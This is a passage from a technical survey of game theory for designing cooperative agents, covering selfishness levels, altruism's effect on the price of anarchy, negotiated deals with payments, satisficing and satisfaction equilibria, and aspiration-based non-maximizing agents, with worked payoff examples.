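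*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses standard letters for the four payoffs: *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for a lone defector and *S* for a lone cooperator. Here *T* stands for "temptation", not a threshold. In this notation, the condition is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The all-or-nothing giving game has payoffs ten times as large, so its condition is also δ ≥ ½.

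The sizes of the payoffs matter, not only their order, because the agent weighs a gain now against losses later. The agent does not have to compare its payoffs with its partner's, but it must observe the partner's moves correctly, since under permanent retaliation a single misread move ends cooperation for good. Milder punishments allow cooperation to resume after a mistake, but they deter defection only if the game is expected to last longer. If both agents defect for *k* rounds after a defection and then start again, the defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each of those rounds, so cooperation requires δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. This means δ must be at least about 0.54 for three rounds of punishment and about 0.62 for two, while one round is never enough if the game might end.

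If both agents know which round is the last, the argument fails. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there whatever happened before. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Even without a known last round, permanent defection remains an equilibrium for every δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents but does not guarantee it.

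Unlike a self-interested agent, an altruistic agent can't credibly threaten permanent retaliation. Once its partner defects in every round, the altruist can keep the total payoff at 3 per round by cooperating, while retaliation would lower it to 2. A self-interested partner that knows this can defect forever and collect 3 each round. The pair then produces a total of 3 per round, less than the 4 produced by two self-interested agents that sustain cooperation. The altruist could justify a temporary punishment if it expected its partner to cooperate afterwards.

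### Negotiated deals

Agents that hold different resources may be able to trade instead. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies agents that each start with some indivisible items. A deal can move any number of items among any number of agents. Each agent's payoff depends only on the items it holds, though two items may be worth more together than separately.

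Agents can also pay each other as part of a deal, and a self-interested agent accepts only if it ends up strictly better off after the payment. Suppose agent 1 holds an item that is worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. If agent 2 buys it for 5.5, each is 1.5 better off.

Endriss and colleagues prove that payments acceptable to everyone exist exactly when a deal raises the sum of payoffs, not counting money. If every agent that takes part gains more than it pays, the sum must have risen, because the payments add up to zero. Conversely, if the sum rises, the agents can use payments to offset every gain and loss and then split the surplus equally. In the example, the surplus is 3, so each agent gets 1.5.

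It follows that any sequence of such deals ends with the highest possible sum, whichever deals the agents make first. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the items and each deal raises the sum, so trading must eventually stop. It cannot stop while a distribution with a higher sum exists, because moving straight to that distribution would be an acceptable deal.

Altruistic agents would accept the same reallocations, since they also want the sum to rise. An earlier overview by Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2005) describes a "team worker" that accepts a deal only if it increases the total for its team, which is the altruist's rule if the team includes everyone. The two types differ in who benefits. Altruists would hand over the item for free, leaving agent 1 with 0 and agent 2 with 7, while self-interested agents end with 5.5 and 1.5, counting the money. Where agents can make enforceable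 payments, a designer who cares only about the sum gains nothing from making them altruistic.

The proof allows deals of any complexity, and simple deals are sometimes not enough. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 holds two items that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately. Agent 2 values either item at 3 and the pair at 8. If agent 1 sold one item, it would lose at least 4 in value, and agent 2 would pay less than 3. Selling both raises the total value from 7 to 8, and at a price of 7.5 both agents gain.

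A deal may also need more than two agents. Suppose three agents each hold one machine and get a payoff of 1 if they have a machine they can use:

| | Holds | Can use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B |
| Agent 2 | B | B or C |
| Agent 3 | C | C or A |

At first, agents 2 and 3 have usable machines and the sum is 2. If agent 1 gets B, agent 2 gets C and agent 3 gets A, the sum is 3. No deal between only two agents raises the sum, so all three have to trade in a single deal. If agents 1 and 2 swap, for instance, agent 1 gains what agent 2 loses, so no payment can leave both better off.

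Endriss and colleagues prove that for any deal that does not split into separate deals between different groups of agents, there are payoffs and a starting distribution for which the agents cannot reach the highest sum of payoffs without that deal. A trading protocol that limits the size of deals will therefore fail in some cases, even if every agent only distinguishes good bundles of items from bad ones. But if the value of a bundle is just the sum of its items' values, selling one item at a time is enough.

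Self-interested agents achieve less without money. For example, agent 1 will not give away an item it values at 4, even if agent 2 values it at 7. If agents accept any deal that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off, trading ends in a Pareto-efficient distribution, but the sum of the agents' values may be below its maximum. Such agents reach the maximum if each item is either useful or useless to an agent, all useful items are worth the same, and the values add up, because agents then give away what they cannot use. An agent that insisted on a strict gain for itself would keep items it cannot use, which could prevent this.

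The theorems about payments assume that agents have enough money to pay, that their payoffs can be measured in money, and that they find and accept every deal that would benefit them all. An agent may instead understate its interest to get a better price, and Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that this can prevent a deal when payoffs are not publicly known. Finding a suitable deal may also take too much computation, although agents that stop early keep the gains they have made. In the 2005 overview, Endriss and colleagues also assume that payoffs and the set of agents stay fixed during a negotiation and that moving items costs nothing.

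A designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent needs a different rule for accepting deals. Endriss and colleagues prove that if agents accept exactly those deals that raise the lowest payoff among the participants, trading ends with the whole group's lowest payoff as high as possible. Agents that follow this rule may accept deals that lower their own payoffs, so the rule does not describe self-interest.

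### How much altruism a game needs

If agents can neither repeat the game nor enforce deals, a designer can change what they pursue. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how large this change has to be. They give every agent the utility

*Uᵢ* = *pᵢ* + α(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)

so that it cares about its own payoff plus α times total welfare. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α, from 0 upwards, at which an outcome with the highest possible welfare is a Nash equilibrium.

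In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, 4. An agent that cooperates with a cooperating partner has a utility of 2 + 4α. If it defects, it gets 3 and the total falls to 3, so its utility is 3 + 3α. Cooperation is at least as good when 2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α, or α ≥ 1, so the selfishness level is 1. At that level, the agent maximises 2*p*₁ + *p*₂, which corresponds to a self-weight of two thirds, the same point at which an agent in the giving game switches from keeping its units to giving them away.

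Apt and Schäfer generalise this calculation. For each way one agent could gain by leaving the best outcome, they divide its gain by the resulting loss in total welfare. If the game has only one best outcome, the largest ratio is the selfishness level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and total welfare falls by 1, so the level is 1. Roesch and colleagues give the level for two-player dilemmas as (*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T*) when *T* is greater than *R*. This formula fits games in which a lone cooperator gets 0. If *T* is no greater than *R*, as in the Stag Hunt, the level is 0.

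Less altruism than this can sustain cooperation if the game is repeated. With weight α, the utilities in one round are 2 + 4α for mutual cooperation, 3 + 3α for a lone defector and 1 + 2α for mutual defection. The threat of permanent retaliation then sustains cooperation if the continuation probability δ is at least (1 − α)/(2 + α). This threshold is 0.2 for agents with α = ½, compared with 0.5 for self-interested agents.

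A larger group can lower or raise a game's selfishness level. In one game that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each cooperator gives up *c* so that every other agent gains *b*. The selfishness level is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*). If *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, the level is 1 for two agents but only 1/19 for eleven, because each agent's cooperation helps ten others. The level rises with group size in a public goods game, where a central authority multiplies all contributions by a fixed number and divides the result equally. If the multiplier is 2, the level is 0 for two agents, ½ for four and 0.8 for ten. Each contributed unit still produces 2 units, but the contributor gets back less of it as the group grows.

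A game with a finite selfishness level can still have bad equilibria. Suppose mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 1.5 instead of 1. The level is still 1, because the payoffs for leaving mutual cooperation have not changed. But an agent whose partner defects has a utility of 1.5 + 3α if it also defects and only 3α if it cooperates, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium for every α. Roesch and colleagues prove that setting α to the selfishness level turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt whenever *P* is greater than *T* − *R*. They also use the measure to shape the rewards of learning agents.

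Apt and Schäfer show that no finite α is enough in some games, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource. In a simple version, two agents take amounts *x*₁ and *x*₂, and agent *i* gets *xᵢ*(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). The sum of their payoffs is highest when they take ½ in total, for example 0.25 each. If one agent takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and the sum falls by only 0.0001, so the ratio of gain to loss is 24. If it takes 0.251, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so any agent that gives its own payoff some extra weight will take slightly too much.

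An infinite selfishness level can make a game look worse than it is. In this example, two self-interested agents each take 1/3 and achieve 89 per cent of the highest possible sum. With α = 1, each takes 2/7 and the pair achieves 98 per cent. The selfishness level is still infinite because the definition requires exactly the best outcome. Fully altruistic agents have no reason to deviate from that outcome.

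The selfishness level also depends on the agents' payoffs being comparable. Multiplying all payoffs in a game by the same positive number does not change the level, but rescaling only one agent's payoffs can, so an error in comparing payoffs could make exploitation look optimal. Doubling agent 2's payoffs in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, gives the outcome in which only agent 2 defects a sum of 6, the same as mutual cooperation. The selfishness level falls to one third, but the best outcome that becomes an equilibrium at that level leaves agent 1 with 0 and agent 2 with 6.

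### When altruism lowers welfare

Kenneth Corts showed in a 2006 article in *Economics and Philosophy* that altruists can face coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. He also showed that agents with some concern for others can produce less total welfare than selfish agents, even without a coordination problem.

The first effect can occur when two agents exchange files. Each chooses between an old and a new format. Software for the new format can read both, while software for the old one cannot read new files:

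| | Agent 2: new | Agent 2: old |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: new** | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1: old** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A self-interested agent switches to the new format whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 0 if the other switches and 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't. Both switch, and the sum is 10. Two altruists could also reach this outcome, but if each expects the other to keep the old format, neither will switch, because switching alone would leave the other unable to read the switcher's files and lower the sum from 6 to 4. Both keeping the old format is therefore an equilibrium for altruists.

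This doesn't require strong altruism. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a third of the weight of its own is already willing to stay with the old format, since 3 + ⅓ × 3 equals 4. But the trap depends on pessimistic expectations, because an altruist switches if it thinks its partner is more than 25% likely to switch. Two altruists that could talk beforehand would have no reason to mislead each other, because they want the same outcome.

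The second effect can occur when two agents share a network. Agent 1 can lend agent 2 some memory, at a cost of 1 to itself. Agent 2 can run a light job or a heavy one. The heavy job needs the extra memory to work properly, and it also slows the network, which costs agent 1 another 8:

| | Agent 2: light job | Agent 2: heavy job |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps its memory** | 10, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 lends it** | 9, 5 | 1, 10 |

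If both agents are self-interested, agent 1 keeps its memory, agent 2 does better with the light job, and their payoffs sum to 12. If each agent instead gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, agent 1 lends the memory whichever job it expects agent 2 to run. Lending lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 and raises agent 2's by at least 3, which agent 1 counts as at least 1.5. With the memory, agent 2 gets 5 more from the heavy job than from the light one. The heavy job lowers agent 1's payoff by 8, but agent 2 counts this as only 4, so it runs the heavy job. The payoffs then sum to 11, and agent 1 gets 1 instead of 10.

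This is the only equilibrium for weights between ⅓ and ⅝, so the agents have not failed to coordinate on a better one. Agent 1 cares enough to help agent 2, who still cares too little to avoid misusing the help. Two full altruists would choose lending and the light job, for a sum of 14. By the theorem on negotiated deals, two self-interested agents could reach the same sum if they could enforce payments. A small increase in concern for others can therefore be worse than none, even in a game where full altruism gives the best result.

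### Altruism in congestion games

Examples like these show that altruism can do harm, but not how much. Computer scientists have calculated limits on the harm in congestion games, in which agents choose resources such as roads or servers that slow down as more agents use them, and each agent wants a short delay. They measure the harm with the price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal.

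Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give each agent a weight between 0 and 1, here called β. The agent minimises (1 − β) times its own cost plus β times the total cost. It is self-interested at β = 0 and altruistic at β = 1, and the selfishness level of the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to β = ½. If delays grow linearly with the number of users and all agents have the same weight, the price of anarchy is

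(5 + 4β)/(2 + β)

Caragiannis and co-authors proved this bound in 2010 for agents that do not randomise, and Chen and colleagues extended it to broader notions of equilibrium. The bound rises from 2.5 for self-interested agents to 3 for altruists.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows where the 3 comes from. Retold in terms of machines, it has three agents that each own a slow and a fast machine. A slow machine delays each user by 2 for every agent using it, and a fast one by 1. Each agent can run its job either on its own two machines or on both other agents' slow machines and the next agent's fast one. If all three use their own machines, each agent's delay is 2 + 1 = 3, and the total is 9. If all three use the others' machines, each slow machine has two users, so each agent's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27.

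Suppose the agents are in the second situation and one considers returning to its own machines. Two others are using its slow machine and one its fast machine, so its cost would be 6 + 2 = 8, which is 1 less than it is now. A self-interested agent would therefore go back. An agent's cost is lower when it uses its own machines, whatever the others do, so three self-interested agents reach the optimum. An altruist has no reason to go back, because the others' costs would rise by 1 overall and the total would stay at 27. Three altruists can therefore remain at three times the lowest total cost.

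Altruism can raise the total cost without limit in cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split its fixed price. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) proves that when *n* agents all put weight β on the total cost and 1 − β on their own, the total at equilibrium can be up to *n*/(1 − β) times the lowest possible. Suppose ten agents with β = ½ all use a facility that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. Each pays 2. An agent that switched alone would pay 1, but the total would rise to 21 because the group would be paying for both facilities. The agent's weighted cost is 11 either way, so it has no reason to switch. Full altruists (β = 1) would stay however expensive the first facility was, because switching alone would always add 1 to the total.

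In other games, altruism helps or makes no difference:

| Type of game | Self-interested (β = 0) | Halfway (β = ½) | Altruistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delays, agents may use several resources | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Shared costs, *n* agents | *n* | 2*n* | No limit |
| Linear delays, each agent picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Linear delays, very many tiny agents | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
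| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, each job needs one machine from a common pool. These figures apply when agents do not randomise. Chen and colleagues show that if agents do randomise, the worst case is at least 2, whatever their weights. In the fourth row, each agent is too small to affect delays noticeably, like one driver in a city. In valid utility games, agents seek benefits instead of avoiding costs, and the group loses when their choices overlap. The price of anarchy in these games is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium.

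Chen and colleagues explain the increases by noting that one agent's move can affect many others. An altruist takes these effects into account, so it may stay where a self-interested agent would move. More outcomes then become stable, including some very bad ones, but good outcomes should also become stable for the same reason. They prove that the best equilibrium with linear delays costs at most 2/(1 + β) times the lowest cost, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. Altruism can thus improve the best equilibrium and worsen the worst one in the same class of games.

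How much the worst case matters depends on whether agents would stay in it. In the example with three agents, the altruist is indifferent between staying and returning to its own machines. If it returns, the total remains 27, but the next agent can then lower it to 21 by doing the same, and the third can lower it to 9. Chen and colleagues cite a related 2012 result by Igal Milchtaich, that greater altruism can lower a group's total payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable.

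Mixed populations are harder to analyse. Chen and colleagues study jobs that each need one machine from a common pool. They prove that if a fraction *a* of the agents are altruists and the rest are self-interested, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2*a*)/(3 − *a*) when agents do not randomise. This bound is 1.2 when half the agents are altruists and 1.33 when none are. The proof requires that every agent's type stays fixed and that altruists know how their choices affect total delay. It does not cover whether a principal would do better by replacing its altruist with a self-interested agent.

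Agents with different weights may also have no equilibrium unless they randomise. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik find that partly altruistic agents often have no equilibrium without randomising, and that deciding whether a given game has one is computationally hard. When delays are linear, however, even agents with different degrees of altruism reach an equilibrium if they take turns improving their own utility.

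## Proofs about agents that settle for good enough

An agent that settles for good enough may keep its choice even when it could do better. An outcome can therefore be stable without being a Nash equilibrium, as long as every agent finds its own choice acceptable. Agents can judge an action by its rank among the alternatives, by whether it reaches a threshold, or by whether its benefits justify its drawbacks, and the standard they use determines which outcomes are stable. Most of these proofs are about plain satisficers.

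### Accepting one of the best few actions

In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) rank each agent's actions by how well they do against what the others are doing. The agents are in a satisficing equilibrium if each plays one of its top *k* actions, where *k* may differ between agents. If *k* = 1 for everyone, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. If *k* = 2 for everyone, each agent plays its best or second-best response.

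The definition uses only rankings, so it applies even where the sizes of payoffs aren't meaningful. It also covers agents that settle for less without intending to. For example, an agent that has time to examine all but one of its actions, and picks the best of those, always ends up with one of its top two.

When there are many agents and every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, only about 63 per cent of games have a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every agent plays its best response. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that nearly all games have an equilibrium if one agent may play its second-best response instead, and that the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

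These figures come from counting equilibria. A random game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average. With many agents, the number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, so the chance that a game has none is 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. If any one of *n* agents may play its second-best action, the average rises to *n* + 1 and the chance of having none falls to about *e*^−(*n* + 1). For 30 agents with two actions each, the error bound in the proof implies that at least 99.8 per cent of games have such an equilibrium. If only one particular agent may settle for second best, about 86 per cent of games have one.

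Some games still have no equilibrium. For example, if two agents have two actions each, and one wants to match the other's action while the other wants to differ, then one of them is playing its worst action in every outcome. With two agents and ten actions each, an equilibrium always exists if both accept any of their top six actions, but it may not exist if they accept only their top five.

Real games are not drawn at random, so the 63 per cent figure is weak evidence about any particular system. Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that satisficing equilibria exist in games where the agents' rankings nearly match a common ranking. In one example, firms all prefer production processes with less congested inputs. If each firm also slightly prefers to share a process with a particular competitor, the game may have no pure Nash equilibrium, but it still has a satisficing equilibrium with *k* =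 2.

Agents can usually find these equilibria by simple adjustment. In the process that Pradelski and Tarbush study, each agent reconsiders its action at random times. If anything has changed since it last chose, it picks one of its top *k* responses at random. Otherwise, it keeps its current action. When every agent's *k* is at least 2, the share of games in which the process fails to settle approaches zero as the number of agents grows.

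### Double or Dozen

Pradelski and Tarbush invented a game called Double or Dozen, in which two players each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the smaller one gets that number plus 12, and the other gets the number it wrote. If the numbers are the same, each player gets double that number.

If agent 2 writes 10, agent 1 gets 20 by also writing 10 and 21 by writing 9. The best response to 9 is 8, to 8 it is 7, and so on down to 1. But the best response to 1 is 10, because matching would earn only 2. Best responses cycle, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

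If both agents accept a second-best response, they can settle at 10 and 10. No other pair of numbers is stable. At 9 and 9, for example, each gets 18 but could get 20 by writing 8 or 19 by writing 7, so 9 is only third best. The stable outcome also gives the highest possible combined payoff, 40. Each agent passes up a gain of 1 that would reduce its partner's payoff by 10. Pradelski and Tarbush find that several other standard concepts, including Nash equilibrium with randomising, predict low numbers or widely spread choices instead.

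Second-best responses do not always lead to one good outcome. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each request a sum of money, here from $2 to $11. If the requests are equal, each player gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower amount, plus $2 for the lower bidder and minus $2 for the higher bidder. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to request $2. With *k* = 2, every pair of equal requests is stable, as are a few unequal pairs. People in experiments tend to request large amounts, which fits the theory, but Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that predicting this would also require a theory of how players select an equilibrium.

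In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has only two actions, so when *k* = 2 all four outcomes are satisficing equilibria, including those in which a lone cooperator gets 0. Accepting the second-best action therefore allows cooperation but does not single it out. Mutual defection remains stable for every *k*, because raising *k* never removes an equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that satisficing equilibrium excludes almost all outcomes in most games with many agents, but only if no agent accepts its worst action. Setting *k* = 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks that condition, because the second-best of two actions is also the worst.

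Rank also depends on how finely a designer divides the options. With *k* = 2, an agent in the giving game may give everything if its only choices are all or nothing, but at most 1 unit if it can give any whole number.

### Meeting every agent's threshold

*Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Ross and Chaib-draa, 2006) studies agents that know only their own payoffs and so cannot work out what the others will do. Each agent is satisfied with any payoff that reaches its threshold, which does not depend on how many other actions are available. An outcome that satisfies every agent is a satisfaction equilibrium, because none has a reason to change its action.

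*Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to radio devices that share frequencies and interfere with one another. Each device tries to reach the minimum data rate it needs, regardless of whether the others reach theirs.

For the two project partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, the satisfaction equilibria depend on the threshold:

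| Threshold of both agents | Outcomes that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| 0 or lower | All four |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Mutual cooperation only |
| Above 2 | None |

With a threshold of 1.5, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents, even if they do not care about each other. Mutual defection leaves both unsatisfied, and if only one agent defects, the cooperator is unsatisfied. Setting *k* = 2 cannot single out cooperation in this game.

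If no single outcome meets every agent's threshold, no satisfaction equilibrium exists. Randomising does not help, because Perlaza and colleagues require each agent to be satisfied with certainty, so every possible outcome would have to satisfy everyone. They also define a weaker equilibrium in which each agent is satisfied with probability at least 1 − ε. Such an equilibrium exists for some ε below 1 whenever each agent has at least one outcome that satisfies it.

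The weaker version may guarantee very little. Suppose both agents have a threshold of 3, which only a lone defector can reach. If each independently defects with probability ½, each is satisfied a quarter of the time, so ε is ¾. No other choice of independent probabilities gives both agents a higher chance of being satisfied.

A designer might try to describe such agents as maximisers with a utility of 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. Every satisfaction equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, but Perlaza and colleagues give an example to show that the reverse does not hold. The cells show who is satisfied:

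| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: top** | Neither | Both |
| **Agent 1: bottom** | Agent 1 only | Neither |

Bottom left is a Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 is satisfied, and agent 2 gains nothing by moving right alone. If agent 2 moves right anyway, agent 1 is no longer satisfied and so has a reason to move to the top, which satisfies both. Agents that keep experimenting while unsatisfied can therefore leave an outcome that a maximiser has no reason to leave.

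An agent that settles for good enough may have several satisfactory actions and no rule for choosing among them, so Perlaza and colleagues add one. A device chooses the satisfactory action that takes the least effort, such as transmitting at the lowest power that meets its needs. The rule is meant to save the device's battery, but as a side effect it can also benefit other devices, because a weaker signal should interfere less with them.

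### Where the threshold comes from

To produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer has to set the agents' thresholds above 1 and no higher than 2, which requires knowing the payoffs. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object more generally that a threshold set too low makes an agent perform worse than it needs to, while one set too high leaves it no acceptable option. To set the threshold well, the agent would first have to find the best option it can attain, which is the search that satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary. With several agents, what is satisfactory for one may also depend on what is satisfactory for another.

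The objection is weaker when a threshold represents a need than when it represents a reasonable level of ambition. The Maasai herders' minimum of 64 animals, for example, depends on what keeps a herd viable, not on the largest herd anyone could own. Even so, a designer can know what an agent needs without knowing whether every agent can have it.

Stirling and colleagues propose to replace the threshold with a comparison of benefits and costs. They give each option *u* two scores. Its selectability, *p*_S(*u*), measures how far it advances the agent's goal, and its rejectability, *p*_R(*u*), measures how much of the agent's resources it uses. Each set of scores adds up to 1 across all options, like probabilities. An option is good enough if

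*p*_S(*u*) ≥ *q* *p*_R(*u*)

where a higher *q* makes the agent stricter about costs. They then discard any option if another offers at least as much benefit for less cost, or more benefit for no more cost.

Stirling and Moon prove in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* that at least one option always passes when *q* is 1 or less. If every option failed, each selectability would be below *q* times the matching rejectability. Summing over all options would then give 1 < *q*, a contradiction. The test therefore avoids one of the problems with thresholds, which is that they can leave the agent with no acceptable option.

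Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, illustrate the test with a choice among five cars. The benefit is the sum of points for performance and reliability, and the cost comes from reversing the points for affordability:

| Car | Benefit points | Cost points | Selectability | Rejectability | Good enough at *q* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.067 | Yes |
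| B | 8 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.333 | No |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.133 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Yes, but C costs less |
| E | 6 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.267 | No |

Stirling and colleagues call this kind of test "intrinsic" because it compares two attributes of the same option, instead of comparing the option with others or with a fixed standard. But if the dealer sells B, D and E, leaving only A and C, then C's selectability is 6/10 and its rejectability is 2/3, or about 0.67. Although nothing about C has changed, it is no longer good enough.

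This happens because the scores have to add up to 1. At *q* = 1, an option passes if its ratio of benefit to cost is at least as high as the ratio of total benefit to total cost for the whole menu. The total ratio is 2 (30 to 15) for all five cars and about 3.3 (10 to 3) for A and C alone, while C's own ratio is 3 in both cases. So the method does have a threshold, which the agent calculates from the available options. The agent has to score every option before it can approve any of them, though it does not have to find the best one first.

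The guarantee that at least one option passes also has a disadvantage. Stirling and colleagues suggest that an agent that finds no good enough option could take this as a sign to look for more options. When *q* is 1 or below, a single agent never gets this sign, however bad its options are. The agent could instead compare benefits and costs directly in a common unit such as money, without making each set of scores add up to 1. Whether an option passes would then not depend on which other options are available, but every option might fail.

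### Joint decisions and conditional altruism

For several agents, Stirling and colleagues give a benefit score and a cost score to each combination of actions. To score one agent's action, they add up the scores of all the combinations that include it. In one of their examples, agent 1 chooses A or B while agent 2 chooses C or D:

| Combination | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.28 | 0.30 |
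| A, D | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, D | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At *q* = 1, the group accepts A with D and B with C. Alone, agent 1 accepts only A (benefit 0.68, cost 0.60) and agent 2 accepts only C (benefit 0.58, cost 0.50). Their individual choices combine to give A with C, which the group rejects. If everyone lowers *q* to about 0.93, the group accepts this combination too. Stirling and colleagues treat the size of this reduction as a measure of how much the agents have to compromise.

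Stirling and Moon prove that any action an agent finds good enough for itself belongs to at least one combination of actions that is good enough for the group. So no agent is completely shut out of a negotiation. The theorem does not guarantee that the agents' preferred actions belong to the same combination, and in the example they do not.

Stirling and colleagues use two numbers to describe the agents' attitudes in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first, here *d*, is the value the pair places on rejecting mutual cooperation. The second, here *v*, is the value it places on rejecting mutual defection, which reflects a willingness to risk being the lone cooperator. At *q* = 1, mutual cooperation is good enough for the pair if *v* is at least *d*, and mutual defection is good enough if *v* is at most ½. With *d* = 0.1, a pair with *v* = 0.6 accepts only mutual cooperation, while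 a pair with *v* = 0.4 accepts either outcome.

Neither score includes the payoffs, so changing how much a lone cooperator loses would not change the result unless the designer also changed *d* and *v*. The pair with *v* = 0.6 cooperates because the designer assumes it is willing to take the risk, so the example does not explain why agents would be willing.

Archibald and colleagues analyse a small Ultimatum game in a similar way. A proposer offers a high or low share of some money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer has a greed index τ and the responder an indignation index δ, both between 0 and 1. At *q* = 1, the high offer is good enough if τ is at most 1/(2 − δ). This limit is about 0.83 for a responder with δ = 0.8 and about 0.56 for one with δ = 0.2, so a proposer with τ = 0.7 makes the high offer to the first and the low offer to the second. The proposer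 is sensibly more generous to the more indignant responder, but the sizes of the two offers again don't affect its choice.

In these models, an agent's preferences can also depend on what another agent wants, not only on what that agent does. Archibald and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of altruism. A categorical altruist always gives up its own interest, while a conditional (or "situational") altruist does so only if the other agent wants to take advantage of the sacrifice.

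Suppose two robots meet at a doorway. The first prefers to wait if the second most wants to go through, and otherwise prefers to go first. If the second robot's preferences put a weight of 0.9 on going through, the first puts 0.9 on waiting and 0.1 on going. If that weight is 0.2, the first puts 0.2 on waiting and 0.8 on going. When waiting and going have equal cost scores of 0.5, the first robot waits in the 0.9 case and goes ahead in the 0.2 case, where the second robot would probably not use the chance to go through.

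Archibald and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that ordinary utilities cannot express this behaviour, because an altruistic agent with ordinary utilities also helps only when the other agent gains more than the helper loses. If the altruistic agent does not know what the other wants, it can average over the possibilities. The criticism applies better to a selfless agent. Conditional preferences still make it easier to model a large group, because a designer can specify how a few agents influence one another and then combine these local relationships.

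### When good enough includes the best

None of these standards prevents a plain satisficer from maximising. In Pradelski and Tarbush's theory, every pure Nash equilibrium is also a satisficing equilibrium. In Stirling and Moon's theory, whenever any option passes the test, the option with the greatest benefit minus *q* times its cost also passes.

A satisficing agent with a threshold of 1.5 and a cooperating partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Both payoffs meet its threshold, so it may defect and leave its partner with 0. Mutual cooperation is stable if satisfied agents keep their current actions, but nothing makes a plain satisficer start cooperating. A satisficing agent that uses its surplus to help others would cooperate here, because both actions meet its threshold and cooperation gives its partner 2 instead of 0.

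Another way to rule out maximising is to give the agent's target an upper limit. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that aim to bring the expected totals of one or more measures into a chosen range, called an aspiration set. In one example, the goal is to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. They too are concerned about the side effects of maximising without limit.

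The agent keeps its target attainable by updating it at every step. Suppose it aims for an expected total of 10 units, and its first action yields 2 or 6 with equal probability. It can then aim for 8 more units in the first case and 4 more in the second. If it can get at most 7 more units, it can aim for 7 and 5 instead. The totals are then 9 and 11, which still average 10. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent that starts with an attainable target can always continue in this way. The guarantee covers the average, so a single run may miss the target.

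In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that aims for an expected payoff of exactly 2 must cooperate with a cooperating partner, because any chance of defecting would raise its expected payoff above 2. If the agent accepts any expected payoff from 2 to 2.5, it may defect up to half the time. If the range includes 3, it may always defect, as a payoff-maximizing agent would.

Stirling and colleagues' objection also applies to aspirations, because the guarantee holds only for attainable ones. Dima and colleagues' method reduces the work involved. With one measure, the agent needs two reference policies, one with an expected total at or below some value in the aspiration set and one at or above it. It can mix them to achieve that value, so it does not have to find the best policy. The agent can use any freedom left within the aspiration set to behave more safely, and Dima and colleagues discuss several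 criteria for choosing more cautious actions.

The proof covers a single agent with a complete model of its environment. The probability of each result must depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Another agent fits this model only if its behaviour is predictable in the same way. If the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma unexpectedly starts to defect, the agent can get at most 1, so it cannot meet an aspiration of 2.

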